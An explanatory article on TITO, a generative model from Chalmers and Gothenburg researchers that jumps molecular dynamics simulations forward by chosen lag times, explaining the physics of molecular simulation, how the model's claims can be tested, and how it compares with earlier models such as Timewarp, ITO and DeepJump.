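# TITO, an AI model that speeds up molecular simulation for drug discovery

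## The announcement and how molecules are simulated

TITO (Transferable Implicit Transfer Operators) is an AI model that predicts how a molecule's atoms will be arranged after a chosen interval of time. Chemists usually learn this from molecular dynamics (MD), a simulation in which a computer calculates the forces on every atom, moves the atoms a tiny distance, and repeats both steps millions or billions of times. TITO skips the intermediate steps. A user supplies a configuration (an arrangement of the atoms) and an interval ranging from picoseconds (trillionths of a second) to nanoseconds (billionths), and the model returns a plausible later configuration.

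Three researchers at Chalmers University of Technology and the University of Gothenburg, in Sweden, built TITO: Juan Viguera Diez, Mathias Schreiner and Simon Olsson, who led the work. Chalmers publicised it in June 2026 with the press release *AI fast-forwards molecular simulations by 10,000-fold*. On 12 June, a Swedish research-news site published a version by Delaryd (2026), *Ny AI-modell kan korta vägen till nya läkemedel*.

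Chalmers made several claims that need different kinds of evidence. It said that TITO predicts motion as well as shape, including, in Olsson's words, "how quickly and through which pathways" a molecule changes. Chalmers also said that the results agree with the laws of physics, that the model works on molecules absent from its training, that it runs more than 10,000 times faster than conventional simulation, and that it could in the long term speed up the testing of new drugs. Olsson added that the training examples cover only tens of nanoseconds, yet the model can predict changes over a period a thousand times longer. As far as the team knows, nobody had done this before with a method that works for many different molecules. Near the end of the release, Chalmers notes that the researchers have so far tried the method only on small molecules, with simplified solvents and at one temperature.

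The research was available well before it was publicised. Viguera Diez, Schreiner and Olsson (2025) posted a preprint, *Transferable Generative Models Bridge Femtosecond to Nanosecond Time-Step Molecular Dynamics*, in October 2025 and submitted the work to the journal *Science Advances* on the 20th of that month. The journal accepted it on 9 March 2026 and published it on 8 April, with the same title and a nearly identical abstract (Viguera Diez, Schreiner and Olsson, 2026). On 23 March, Viguera Diez and Olsson (2026) also placed the code in a public archive, under a licence that lets anyone reuse it with credit. The code repository includes the trained model's weights and instructions for fetching the training data, so outsiders can run the model.

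Viguera Diez, the lead author, is an industrial doctoral student at the drug company AstraZeneca, and the paper lists the company's Molecular AI group in Gothenburg as a second address. The three authors declare no competing interests. They acknowledge funding from the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation, the Swedish Research Council and Chalmers, but none from AstraZeneca.

### From forces to motion

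TITO learned from molecular dynamics (MD) simulations, and its developers tested it against them, so most of the claims about it concern how well it imitates MD. An MD simulation starts from the position of every atom. A formula called the force field calculates the whole molecule's energy from those positions. It treats each chemical bond as a spring with a preferred length, so stretching or squeezing the bond by a distance d adds energy in proportion to d². Similar terms cover the angles between neighbouring bonds and the twisting of one part of the molecule about another. Atoms that aren't bonded to each other attract or repel through their electric charges. They also attract weakly at moderate distances and repel when they come too close.

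The force on an atom is the downhill slope of this energy:

F = −∂U/∂x

Here U is the energy and x the atom's position. Newton's second law then gives the acceleration, a = F/m, with m the atom's mass. The program assumes that the force barely changes during a short time step Δt, and moves the atom accordingly:

new position = old position + vΔt + ½(F/m)(Δt)²

where v is the atom's velocity. It then updates the velocity, calculates the forces afresh at the new positions, and goes round again. Hollingsworth and Dror (2018), in *Molecular dynamics simulation for all*, compare the result to a three-dimensional movie of the molecule, with every atom in view in every frame.

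A simulation is only as accurate as its force field. Researchers fit the force field's numbers, such as the stiffness of each spring and the charge on each atom, to quantum-mechanical calculations and usually to some experiments. Hollingsworth and Dror report that force fields have improved substantially but remain imperfect, and that chemical bonds cannot form or break in ordinary MD. Both limits carry over to TITO because it is trained on MD trajectories. Olsson describes its validation as a comparison with further simulations by standard numerical methods. If a force field makes a molecule bend incorrectly, a model that imitates the simulation perfectly will reproduce the error, and comparing it with more simulations that use the same force field will not reveal it.

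MD is limited by its time step, which must be short enough to follow the fastest motion in the molecule, usually the stretching of a bond to hydrogen, the lightest atom. Duke University (2025) works through the example of water in its course slides. The fastest stretch of water's oxygen–hydrogen bonds has a frequency of 3,700 cm⁻¹ in spectroscopic units. Multiplying by the speed of light, 3 × 10¹⁰ cm per second, gives about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ vibrations per second, so one vibration lasts about 9 femtoseconds. (A femtosecond is 10⁻¹⁵ seconds; the English press release misprints this as 10¹⁵.) A common rule of thumb is to take at least ten steps per vibration, which means a step of 0.9 femtoseconds or less.

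Longer steps make the simulation less accurate and can also make it fail. An atom under a large force travels too far in one step, lands where the spring pulls it back even harder, and overshoots again, until the atoms jump about at random and the simulation fails. *New ways to boost molecular dynamics simulations* reports step limits of about 1.75 femtoseconds for the stretching of bonds to hydrogen, 2.5 for the bending of angles that involve hydrogen, and around 3.5 for bonds between heavier atoms.

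Programmers can lengthen the time step to 2 femtoseconds by holding the fastest-vibrating bonds at a fixed length, or to as much as 4 femtoseconds by making the hydrogen atoms artificially heavy so that they vibrate more slowly, according to Mehrafrooz, Mleziva and colleagues (2026) in *How We Simulate Nanopores*. These savings are useful but small compared with the gap that remains.

At one femtosecond per step, simulating a microsecond (10⁻⁶ seconds) of molecular motion takes a billion (10⁹) steps, and a millisecond takes a trillion. *Implicit Transfer Operator Learning* (Schreiner, Winther and Olsson, 2023), an earlier paper from the same line of research, gives an upper timescale of about a tenth of a second for some of the processes that determine how strongly and for how long a drug binds. Simulating a tenth of a second takes 10¹⁴ steps, and each new molecule needs its own simulation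 from the beginning. The simulated time can't be divided among many computers, because each step starts from the positions that the previous step produced.

The first MD simulation of a protein, in 1977, covered 9.2 picoseconds of the motion of a protein with 58 amino acids, according to the review *Bridging Molecular Docking to Molecular Dynamics in Exploring Ligand-Protein Recognition Process*. At one femtosecond per step, that would be 9,200 steps.

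### Heat, valleys and rare crossings

Newton's laws alone describe a molecule cut off from the world. A real one sits in surroundings at some temperature, and these jostle it constantly. Langevin dynamics, the form of MD that TITO imitates, adds two terms to the force to represent the jostling:

ma = F − mγv + R

The middle term is friction, which drains energy from the moving atom, and γ sets its strength. R is a random kick that the program draws at every step from a bell curve, which is wider at higher temperatures. Friction and kicks balance so that the molecule stays, on average, at the chosen temperature. Two simulations that start from the same configuration will drift apart because the kicks differ. This matters for TITO because it means a model has no single correct future to predict, and only the statistics repeat from run to run.

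The most basic of these statistics is the Boltzmann distribution, the long-run share of time that a molecule at fixed temperature spends in each configuration. It follows directly from the energy:

p(x) ∝ exp(−U(x)/kT)

Here T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. Their product, kT, is the natural unit of thermal energy, about 0.6 kilocalories per mole at room temperature. Each additional kT of energy makes a configuration about 2.7 times rarer. A long enough MD run will visit configurations in these proportions.

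Running a simulation for long enough is the real difficulty, as a simple example shows. If a molecule's two halves can twist about one bond, its energy plotted against the angle of twist might form a curve with two valleys, A and B, separated by a ridge. Most of the time, the kicks only move the molecule around within one valley. Rarely, a run of kicks happens to push in the same direction and carries it over the ridge into the other valley, where it moves around as before. Each valley is a metastable state, a group of similar configurations in which the molecule stays for a long time before crossing to another.

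Depth alone does not settle which valley the molecule prefers. Say that the floor of B lies 1 kT higher than the floor of A, but B is five times as wide. Each configuration in B is then 2.7 times rarer than one in A, yet there are five times as many of them, and 5/2.7 is about 1.8. The molecule spends roughly 65% of its time in B, the shallower valley. Chemists express such preferences as a free energy, which Viguera Diez and colleagues define for any region of configurations as

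F(region) = −kT ln p(region)

where p(region) is the share of time the molecule spends there. (This F is a free energy, not a force.) The lower the free energy, the more time in that region. In the example B comes out about 0.6 kT lower than A, although its lowest energy is higher. Free energy counts how much room a valley has as well as how deep it is.

The ridge doesn't affect that sum, but the average time before the molecule crosses grows exponentially with the ridge's height. Raising the ridge by 10 kT makes that time about 22,000 times longer without changing the shares of A and B. A model can therefore predict the shares correctly and still get the speeds badly wrong.

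Suppose the average wait in A is one microsecond. A 50-nanosecond simulation that starts in A then has about a 5% chance of including a crossing to B. In the other 95% of cases, the molecule looks settled in A, and the run shows no sign that B exists or that the molecule spends more time there. Measuring the two shares to within about 10% would take about a hundred round trips, or hundreds of microseconds and hundreds of billions of steps. Specialists call this the sampling problem, and it was the main obstacle in MD long before anyone applied generative AI to it.

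### Vacuum, implicit solvent and explicit water

The molecule's surroundings also affect how much computing a simulation takes and how far it can be trusted. Simulating the molecule alone in a vacuum takes the least computing. But without water to weaken the forces between its charges, a molecule with both positive and negative parts will tend to curl up on itself more than it would in water.

Implicit solvent is the next step up. The program adds terms to the force field for the average effect of water, mainly how it weakens electric forces, without simulating individual water molecules. This takes little extra computation, but it misses effects that depend on particular water molecules, such as one that sits in a gap and holds two parts of a molecule together.

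With explicit water, the program simulates every atom of each water molecule, usually along with dissolved salt. This is standard for proteins, but it takes a lot of computation. A cube of water three nanometres across contains about 900 molecules, or 2,700 atoms, while the drug-sized molecule in the middle might have 40 atoms. To avoid an artificial edge to the water, programs usually treat the box as if copies of it filled space in every direction, which is called using periodic boundary conditions.

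Viguera Diez and colleagues trained TITO on room-temperature MD simulations with no explicit solvent. The data covered 12,530 small molecules in a vacuum and 1,457 tetrapeptides (chains of four amino acids, the units of proteins) in implicit water. The press release's phrase "simplified solvent models" slightly overstates this, since the small molecules, by far the larger group, had no solvent. The model does not yet support periodic boundary conditions, and the researchers say it is currently limited to a few hundred atoms.

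### Older ways round the time limit

Researchers have attacked the sampling problem for decades, and some of their methods reappear in the tests of TITO.

The most direct way to simulate longer timescales is to use a faster computer. The Anton machines, which D. E. Shaw Research designed solely for MD, have produced continuous millisecond-scale trajectories of small proteins, each around a trillion steps long. A 2021 paper on the third Anton is subtitled "Twenty microseconds of molecular dynamics simulation before lunch". Few laboratories have such a machine, but more have benefited from graphics processors, the chips also used for modern AI. By 2018, according to Hollingsworth and Dror, one or two inexpensive graphics processors could outperform most of the supercomputers that earlier simulations had needed. Even so, in August 2026 Mehrafrooz and colleagues put the practical limit for all-atom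 MD without special hardware below a millisecond.

Another approach replaces one long run with many short ones. Folding@home, a project that uses volunteers' idle computers, has collected millions of short trajectories. To combine them, researchers sort the configurations into states and count how often the molecule moves from one state to another within a fixed interval. The resulting table of probabilities is called a Markov state model. Suppose that a thousand runs of 10 nanoseconds start in valley A and ten of them end in valley B. The chance of crossing is then about 1% per 10 nanoseconds, and the average wait is about a microsecond, though no single run lasted nearly that long. Running the simulations in parallel gives results sooner but doesn't reduce the total computation, because the thousand runs together still take ten billion steps. If none of the runs reaches B, the table has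 no entry for it.

Enhanced sampling methods make rare crossings happen more often. In *Enhanced sampling methods for molecular dynamics simulations* (2022), Hénin, Lelièvre, Shirts and colleagues review a long list of them and argue that many combine a smaller set of basic ideas. One large family of methods changes the energy. In metadynamics, for instance, the program keeps adding small mounds of energy wherever the molecule has already been, until the valley fills up and the molecule spills over the ridge. The user has to choose in advance which motion to encourage, such as the angle of twist in the example above. For a large molecule the right choice is rarely obvious, and Viguera Diez and colleagues warn that a variable that speeds up one process may hide another. Changing the energy also means that the molecule no longer crosses at its natural speed, which can be recovered afterwards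 only under restrictive conditions.

Replica exchange needs no such choice of motion. The program runs several copies (replicas) of the same molecule side by side at different temperatures. Heat makes ridges easier to cross: one that stands 10 kT high at 300 kelvin, about room temperature, is only 3 kT high at 1,000 kelvin, and a molecule crosses it roughly a thousand times more often. At intervals the program proposes that two copies at neighbouring temperatures swap configurations, and accepts the swap with probability

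min(1, exp[(1/kT₁ − 1/kT₂)(U₁ − U₂)])

where T₁ and U₁ are the temperature and energy of the colder copy, and T₂ and U₂ those of the hotter one. If the colder copy happens to have the higher energy, the swap always goes through; otherwise it goes through only some of the time, and less often the larger the difference in energy. This rule keeps the Boltzmann distribution correct at every temperature. A configuration that crossed the ridge in the heat can in this way work its way down, swap by swap, to the copy at room temperature, which gains a visit to valley B without having had to climb there. The temperatures must lie close enough together for neighbouring copies to have similar energies, or the program would reject nearly every swap.

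Viguera Diez and colleagues ran replica exchange on their small molecules for one microsecond, at eight temperatures from 300 to 1,000 kelvin in steps of 100. On average, 58% of the swaps succeeded, so configurations moved freely between hot and cold. Many real molecules would fall apart at 1,000 kelvin, but the simulated ones stay intact because the force field's spring-like bonds cannot break. The room-temperature copy keeps receiving configurations from its hotter neighbours, so its record does not show how a single molecule would move over time at that temperature. Replica exchange can therefore show that valley B exists and how much time the molecule should spend there, but checking how long the crossing takes still requires a very long run of ordinary MD.

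## The probability of each later arrangement of the atoms

Because random kicks make every run different, TITO learns a transition probability: the probability of each later configuration, given the present one and the time between them. Viguera Diez and colleagues write it as

p(x at t+Δt | x at t)

Here x is the list of all the atoms' positions, the vertical bar means "given", and Δt is the lag time, the interval the model jumps in one run. Each run of TITO returns one configuration, drawn at random according to these probabilities. The prediction is the way the configurations spread out over many runs from the same start, rather than any single configuration.

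Ordinary MD has a transition probability too. For example, 10,000 MD runs might start from the same configuration in valley A, each with different kicks, and stop after a nanosecond. If 9,900 are still in A and 100 have reached B, the transition probability from that configuration is about 99% for A and 1% for B. It also describes how the bonds, angles and twists vary within each valley. Runs stopped after a picosecond or a second would also have some spread of end points, so a transition probability exists for every lag time, even when measuring it would take too much computation.

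In a simplified dynamics without inertia, Schreiner and colleagues write the distribution of positions after a single MD step as a bell curve centred slightly downhill of the present position. This holds only for very short steps. A nanosecond contains a million of them, and the resulting distribution can have several separate peaks, one for each energy valley the molecule can reach in that time. The Fokker–Planck equation describes how a probability distribution drifts and widens under forces and random kicks. Its solution for a distribution that starts at a single point, known as the Green's function, is the transition probability. Viguera Diez and colleagues base their method on this solution. MD samples a close approximation of it at femtosecond intervals, but it also exists for much longer intervals, so a model can in principle learn it directly.

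A molecule of 40 atoms has 120 coordinates, and no usable formula gives their joint distribution a nanosecond later, so the model has to learn it from examples. Viguera Diez and colleagues trained TITO on lag times of up to 1 nanosecond for small molecules and 5 nanoseconds for tetrapeptides. These limits apply to a single jump, so to cover more time, a user chains jumps, using each result as the next starting point.

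### A molecule with two valleys

A molecule with only two metastable states, A and B, is enough to illustrate most of the theory. Suppose that in each nanosecond a molecule in A has a 0.01 chance of moving to B, a molecule in B has a 0.03 chance of moving to A, and nothing else about the molecule affects these chances.

At equilibrium, as many molecules leave A as enter it. If a and b are the shares of molecules in the two valleys, then

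0.01a = 0.03b, with a + b = 1

so a = 0.75 and b = 0.25. Over a long run the molecule spends 75% of its time in A.

A molecule that starts in A can end up in B two nanoseconds later in two ways. It can stay in A for the first nanosecond and then cross, with probability 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, or cross in the first nanosecond and stay in B, with probability 0.01 × 0.97 = 0.0097. The total is 0.0196, slightly less than twice 0.01, mostly because some molecules cross and come back.

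The same arithmetic works for any starting mixture. The share in B after one more nanosecond is

b′ = 0.01(1 − b) + 0.97b = 0.01 + 0.96b

and subtracting 0.25 from both sides gives

b′ − 0.25 = 0.96(b − 0.25)

So the gap between the present share and the equilibrium share shrinks to 96% of its size every nanosecond. Mathematicians call 0.96 an eigenvalue, and here it is just 1 − 0.01 − 0.03. The relaxation timescale is the time the gap takes to shrink to 1/e, or about 37%, of its starting size:

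timescale = −(1 ns)/ln 0.96 ≈ 24.5 ns

This is shorter than the average stay in either valley (100 nanoseconds in A and 33 in B) because crossings in both directions help remove the initial imbalance.

Now divide both chances by ten, to 0.001 and 0.003. The balance equation becomes 0.001a = 0.003b, which has the same solution, 75% and 25%. But the eigenvalue is now 0.996 and the timescale about 250 nanoseconds. If every molecule starts in A, the share in B grows as follows:

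| Time since the start | Share in B, original molecule | Share in B, slower molecule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ns | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 10 ns | 8.4% | 1.0% |
| 100 ns | 24.6% | 8.3% |
| 1,000 ns | 25.0% | 24.5% |

Measuring long-run shares could not distinguish these two molecules, so the speeds TITO predicts must be tested separately. In *Looking Under the Streetlight*, Olsson, Noé and colleagues (2026) criticise developers in their own field for often making claims about a protein's motion but checking only equilibrium properties.

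The example also shows how a model trained on tens of nanoseconds can predict changes over far longer periods, as Olsson remarked. The slower molecule relaxes over 250 nanoseconds, but short runs can measure the probabilities that determine this timescale, as they do for a Markov state model. However, small errors in these probabilities can cause large errors in the timescale. If a model learned 0.002 and 0.006 instead of 0.001 and 0.003, it would misplace well under 1% of molecules in any single jump, but its timescale would be wrong by a factor of two.

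### Moving a whole population

A transition probability starts from one configuration. A transfer operator carries a whole population of configurations forward by one lag time, as Chen, Costa and Zavadlav (2026), in *SupraTITO*, explain in extending TITO's approach to many molecules at once. The operator takes the transition probability from each starting configuration, weights it by how common that configuration is now, and adds up the results:

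ρ_later(x′) = ∫ p(x′ | x) ρ_now(x) dx

where ρ is the share of the population at each configuration. Take 1,000 of the original two-valley molecules, 600 in A and 400 in B. One nanosecond later, on average, A holds 600 × 0.99 + 400 × 0.03 = 606 and B holds 394. Repeating the step brings the numbers ever closer to 750 and 250, which the operator leaves unchanged. For a real molecule the Boltzmann distribution plays that part.

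With two valleys, the operator is a table of four numbers. A Markov state model is a larger table that treats all configurations within a state as if they had the same probabilities of moving to other states. *Machine learning kinetics from molecular dynamics data* (Weare and Dinner, 2026) lists this as a source of error that remains even with unlimited data. Finer states reduce the error but leave less data for each state. *Protein Language Model Embeddings Improve Generalization of Implicit Transfer Operators* (Antoniadis, Pavesi and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, VAMPnets, which uses a neural network to learn how to group configurations into states. TITO only draws samples, without a table or states. Its operator is defined by how this sampling would change a population of configurations, which is why the name contains the word "implicit".

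A real molecule has many eigenvalues, one for each independent way in which a population can be out of balance. Schreiner and colleagues show that the transition probability after N steps is a sum of terms, each multiplied by its own eigenvalue to the power N. The largest eigenvalue is exactly 1 and belongs to equilibrium, which never fades. The rest are smaller than 1, and each has a relaxation timescale:

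timescale = −Δt/ln λ

where λ is the eigenvalue for a lag time Δt. This is why long jumps are possible at all. A wobble that relaxes in 10 picoseconds has shrunk by a factor of e¹⁰⁰ after a nanosecond, so its starting state no longer has any bearing on the outcome. To jump a nanosecond, a model needs the right spread of such wobbles within each valley but none of their history. What it must carry over from the present configuration is the slow part, such as which valley the molecule is in.

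### Memory, and one long jump against several short ones

The two-valley example assumed that the next move depends only on the present valley. Such a process, whose future depends only on its present state, is called Markovian. Langevin dynamics is Markovian if the state includes the position and velocity of every atom. TITO uses only the positions, which don't determine whether a molecule at the top of a ridge is moving towards A or towards B.

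This kind of hidden information gives a process memory, because the recent past gives clues to what the present snapshot leaves out. Weare and Dinner describe the same effect when researchers follow a few chosen variables and ignore the rest. How much it matters depends on the lag time. At the friction settings common in MD, a molecule loses its original velocities to friction and random kicks in roughly a picosecond, so the missing velocities should make little difference after a jump of 100 picoseconds. Velocities are the main hidden information for TITO because its training simulations had no water molecules. If they had, the positions of nearby water molecules would be hidden too, and some of those change slowly.

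Any Markovian process obeys a rule called the Chapman–Kolmogorov condition: one long jump must give the same probabilities as several short jumps that cover the same time. In symbols,

p(z after s+u | x) = ∫ p(z after u | y) p(y after s | x) dy

where y runs over every configuration the molecule might pass through at the intermediate time s. In the two-valley example y can only be A or B, the integral becomes a sum of two terms, and the sum is the earlier 0.0099 + 0.0097 = 0.0196. A model asked for a single two-nanosecond jump from A should therefore give B a probability of 0.0196.

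Suppose the model gave a probability of 0.03 for moving from A to B in two nanoseconds, and 0.09 for returning. The long-run shares would still be 75% and 25%. But the eigenvalue for two nanoseconds would be 0.88, and the timescale would be −2/ln 0.88, or 15.6 nanoseconds, compared with 24.5 nanoseconds from chained one-nanosecond jumps. The molecule's apparent speed would then depend on the lag time the user picked.

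TITO's design does not guarantee that it meets the condition. Viguera Diez and colleagues argue that training on many lag times at once encourages this, and they tested the trained model on a tetrapeptide that was not in the training set. At five lag times from 50 picoseconds to 5 nanoseconds, they compared one jump with a chain of five shorter jumps covering the same time, and the two gave closely similar distributions. Schreiner and colleagues had earlier given TITO's predecessor a harder test, with chains of up to 512 jumps. Their molecule, alanine dipeptide, had been simulated in explicit water that was left out of the model's input, and the distributions still agreed well. Chen and colleagues nonetheless warn that a model given only part of the system is not guaranteed to meet the condition, so each new model needs its own test.

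A model can also satisfy the condition and still be wrong, because the condition only tests whether the model's predictions are consistent with each other. A model in which the molecule never moves passes perfectly, since many jumps of zero length have the same result as one. So does a model that ignores the starting point and always draws from the Boltzmann distribution, and so does the slower molecule above when used as a model of the original. *Kolmogorov-Chapman Maps* (Hassan, Skreta and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a model satisfies the condition and also moves the molecule correctly over vanishingly short times, as the forces and kicks dictate, then under mild mathematical assumptions it must give the true transition probability.

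Hassan and colleagues use this to train a model without any MD trajectories. They build the correct short-time behaviour into the network, then penalise it whenever, say, two 5-femtosecond jumps disagree with one 10-femtosecond jump. So far their jumps reach 100 femtoseconds, a ten-thousandth of TITO's longest for small molecules. TITO does not have the correct short-time behaviour built in, so it relies on direct comparison with MD to rule out a model that is self-consistent but whose dynamics run at the wrong speed.

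### Slow coordinates

Comparing distributions over 120 coordinates is hopeless to do by eye, and most of the coordinates describe fast wobbles that MD already samples well. Researchers therefore look for slow coordinates, the few combinations of atomic positions that change most slowly. The usual method is time-lagged independent component analysis, or TICA. It starts from a long trajectory and a list of features f₁, f₂ and so on, such as distances between atoms or angles of twist, and forms a weighted sum:

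y = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

TICA finds the weights that make y at one moment correlate as strongly as possible with y one lag time later. The resulting combination is the first component, often labelled TIC 1. The second is the slowest combination that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

In the two-valley molecule, a coordinate that equals 0 in A and 1 in B has a correlation of 0.96 with itself a nanosecond later, which equals the eigenvalue. The length of a vibrating bond has a correlation of about zero over that interval. TICA would pick the valley coordinate even if the bond, or a floppy end of the molecule, moved through a larger distance, because it ranks motions by how long they persist rather than by their size. In one study of hydrogen on a rhodium catalyst, reviewed by Weare and Dinner, researchers described the surroundings of each hydrogen atom with 131 features and used TICA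 to reduce these to five.

Most published comparisons between TITO and MD are maps of free energy over the first two TICA components, in which each valley appears as a basin. TICA can only combine features linearly, so it may blend a slow motion with faster ones. Suppose that half of a coordinate's variation comes from which valley the molecule is in and half from rapid jitter. Its correlation after one nanosecond is 0.48, from which the timescale formula gives 1.4 nanoseconds instead of the true 24.5. A lag of 20 nanoseconds reduces the jitter's influence and raises the estimate to about 13. As Schreiner and colleagues note, approximations of this kind make relaxation look too fast. An unusually long timescale is therefore harder to dismiss as an artefact of poor coordinates.

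TICA's other weakness is that it can't find a motion that its trajectory doesn't contain. If the reference run never leaves valley A, no component will separate A from B. Olsson and colleagues point out that good slow coordinates therefore require long MD runs, which are available mainly for the molecules that least need a faster substitute.

### Other models that generate molecular shapes

Several kinds of model address the same sampling problem, and press coverage easily confuses them. The two-valley molecule helps to separate them.

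A Boltzmann generator draws configurations from approximately the Boltzmann distribution and can compute the exact probability ρ(x) with which it produces each one. Its samples can therefore be reweighted, with each counted in proportion to exp(−U(x)/kT)/ρ(x). If a generator produced A and B equally often, the samples in A would get a weight of 1.5 and those in B 0.5, which restores the correct shares of 75% and 25%. Uneven weights reduce the effective sample size, so 1,000 such samples are about as informative as 800 drawn from the exact Boltzmann distribution. Reweighting cannot restore a valley that the generator never samples. Olsson and colleagues warn that a generator that produced only A would have equal weights and a seemingly perfect effective sample size.

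A Boltzmann emulator is faster than a Boltzmann generator and can handle larger molecules, but it doesn't provide the exact probability needed for the correction. Olsson and colleagues describe its goal as finding the common metastable states in roughly the right proportions. Generators and emulators both draw each sample independently of the last. Their samples can show that a molecule spends 75% of its time in A, but this result would be the same for the original molecule and the one that is ten times slower.

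Machine-learned force fields replace the formula for the energy with a neural network, usually fitted to quantum-mechanical calculations, and then run MD with the forces it gives. This can make a simulation more accurate, but Viguera Diez and colleagues note that the program still has to advance in tiny time steps. The more accurate simulations could also provide better training examples for a model like TITO. Some other models directly predict the atoms' new positions and momenta, giving a single answer for each starting state. Their time steps are somewhat longer than MD's but, according to Viguera Diez and colleagues, far shorter than TITO's.

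The models most similar to TITO also generate molecular motion. Timewarp, a model from 2023, draws a later configuration from the present one, but at a fixed lag time of up to half a nanosecond. It can then accept or reject each draw by a rule that keeps the Boltzmann distribution correct in the long run. Schreiner and colleagues judged it good at local structure and weaker on slow motions. *Generative modeling of molecular dynamics trajectories* (Jing, Stark and colleagues, 2024) describes MDGen, which generates a whole series of frames at once. A user can supply the first frame to get the frames that follow, or the first and last frames to get a plausible path between them.

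For a Markovian molecule at equilibrium, the transition probability is enough to calculate the probability of a whole trajectory. The chance of seeing A, A, B at one-nanosecond intervals is A's equilibrium share times the probabilities of the two transitions, 0.75 × 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.7%. Olsson and colleagues use this to argue that researchers should test a trajectory model separately on its shares and its transitions. Modeling whole trajectories instead of transitions makes a practical difference when the end state is fixed. If the molecule is in A now and in B two nanoseconds later, the chance that it was still in A halfway is 0.0099/0.0196, or 51%. MDGen is built to fill in such gaps. With TITO, a user would have to generate many two-jump chains from A and keep the 2% that end in B.

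### Jumping between the scenes of a film

Chalmers University of Technology describes TITO as a way to jump between scenes in "molecular movies" without watching every frame. The comparison correctly conveys that TITO saves computation by skipping intermediate steps, and that the scenes come in order with a known time between them. No Boltzmann generator or emulator provides that order and timing.

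Two jumps of TITO from the same configuration usually lead to different configurations, and neither is more correct than the other. This differs from skipping ahead ten minutes in a film, which always leads to the same scene. TITO is more like a weather forecast. A 30% chance of rain is a claim about many similar days, and nobody can check it against one afternoon. Checking TITO likewise takes many jumps and many molecular dynamics (MD) runs.

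A user also can't recover what happened during a jump, because rerunning TITO with shorter jumps produces a new random history, which may end somewhere else. This limits what TITO can show about pathways. Of the 100-nanosecond jumps that start and end in valley A of the original molecule, about half would miss at least one visit to B. At 5 nanoseconds, TITO's longest jump, only 0.3% would, so a chain of jumps would record nearly every visit for a molecule this slow. TITO can still miss motions that relax faster than the lag time. The crossing itself may take only picoseconds. A one-nanosecond jump would then show the molecule before and after the crossing but not on the ridge, so a user who wants to see how it crossed has to choose a much shorter lag time.

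## How TITO is trained and how it draws the next arrangement

TITO combines two abilities that researchers first demonstrated separately in 2023. Timewarp worked on molecules it had not been trained on, but each trained version could jump by only one interval. Implicit Transfer Operators (ITO), TITO's direct predecessor, could jump by many different intervals but had to be retrained for every molecule.

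### The models before TITO

Klein, Foong and colleagues (2023), in *Timewarp*, trained a neural network on simulations of very short peptides and ran it on different ones. For tetrapeptides, they trained on 1,400 of the 160,000 possible sequences, tested on 30 new ones, and used a lag time of 50 picoseconds. They called Timewarp the first machine-learning method to transfer to unseen small peptides while working directly with the atoms' positions.

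Timewarp's optional check, the accept-or-reject rule mentioned earlier, passes a proposed configuration with a probability that, in simplified form, is

min(1, [μ(new) p(old | new)] / [μ(old) p(new | old)])

Here μ is the Boltzmann distribution and p is the network's own transition probability. If the network proposes a configuration too often, this rule rejects the excess, so the configuration's long-run share is correct even though the network is imperfect. However, the rule rejects most proposals. On dipeptides (two amino acids), Timewarp accepted between 0.03% and 2% of them. With the rule, Timewarp outperformed MD for only about a third of the test tetrapeptides. Without it, the median speed-up was about 50-fold, but the free energies were less accurate.

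The check also distorts the timing. After a rejection the molecule stays where it was, so a hundred rejections in a row look like a molecule that sat perfectly still for 5 nanoseconds. With the check, Timewarp can show what share of its time the molecule spends in each valley, but not how fast it crosses between them.

Schreiner and colleagues designed ITO to keep the timing. They gave the network the lag time as an extra input and trained it on many lag times at once. In the sum of fading terms described earlier, only the powers of the eigenvalues depend on the lag. The underlying motions are the same at every lag, so they expected that examples with short and long lags should all help the network learn them. The evidence that this helps is thin. On an artificial two-dimensional energy surface, the model trained on mixed lags matched the simulation slightly better than models trained on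 one lag each. On alanine dipeptide there was no such difference. Mixing lags did no harm in these tests, and it gave one model that could jump by any of the lags used in training.

Schreiner and colleagues also applied ITO to four small proteins, representing each amino acid as a single point. ITO's average folding and unfolding times were within a factor of three of those from MD. For the protein Trp-cage, for example, ITO gave a folding time of 37 microseconds and MD gave 13.6. But each protein needed its own model, trained on a long simulation of that protein, so a chemist would have to run the slow simulation before they could use ITO.

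Viguera Diez, Schreiner and colleagues (2024), in *Boltzmann priors for Implicit Transfer Operators*, reduced the amount of simulation needed. Their method, BoPITO, splits the transition probability in two:

p(later | now) = Boltzmann distribution + terms that fade as the lag grows

A separately trained Boltzmann generator supplies the first part. The network learns only the second part, which the program multiplies by a factor that shrinks towards zero as the lag grows. At very long lags, BoPITO is therefore certain to draw from the generator's distribution, even if the network has learned the second part badly. On alanine dipeptide and the small protein chignolin, BoPITO needed about a tenth of the data that ITO did to reach the same accuracy.

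BoPITO still could not handle new molecules. It also uses a single fading rate, which would have to change for a model that covers molecules with very different relaxation timescales. TITO does not use this construction, so it can handle new molecules without a Boltzmann generator for each, but it lacks BoPITO's guarantee about long lags.

### Whether TITO was first

Viguera Diez and colleagues describe TITO as, to their knowledge, the first framework to combine physically realistic sampling at many timescales with transfer across both chemical composition and molecular size. TITO was not the first such model to work on many molecules, since Timewarp had done so for peptides two years earlier. Klein and colleagues, who developed Timewarp, cite a transferable model of polymers, although it treated groups of atoms as single particles.

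The closest rival is DeepJump, a protein model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Dos Santos Costa, Ponnapati and colleagues described it in *Accelerating Protein Molecular Dynamics Simulation with DeepJump* (September 2025), a month before TITO's preprint appeared. They trained it on simulations of 5,398 protein domains (compact sections of proteins) and tested it on fast-folding proteins outside the training set. Like TITO, it uses flow matching and takes the jump length as an input, which can be 1, 10 or 100 nanoseconds.

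| Model | Molecules in training | Jump lengths | Tested on unseen molecules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timewarp | 200 dipeptides or 1,400 tetrapeptides | One per model: 0.5 ns or 50 ps | Yes, peptides of the same length |
| ITO | One per model | Many | No |
| BoPITO | One per model | Many | No |
| DeepJump | 5,398 protein domains | 1, 10 and 100 ns | Yes, proteins |
| TITO | Small molecules or tetrapeptides | Any, up to 1 ns or 5 ns | Yes, small molecules and peptides |

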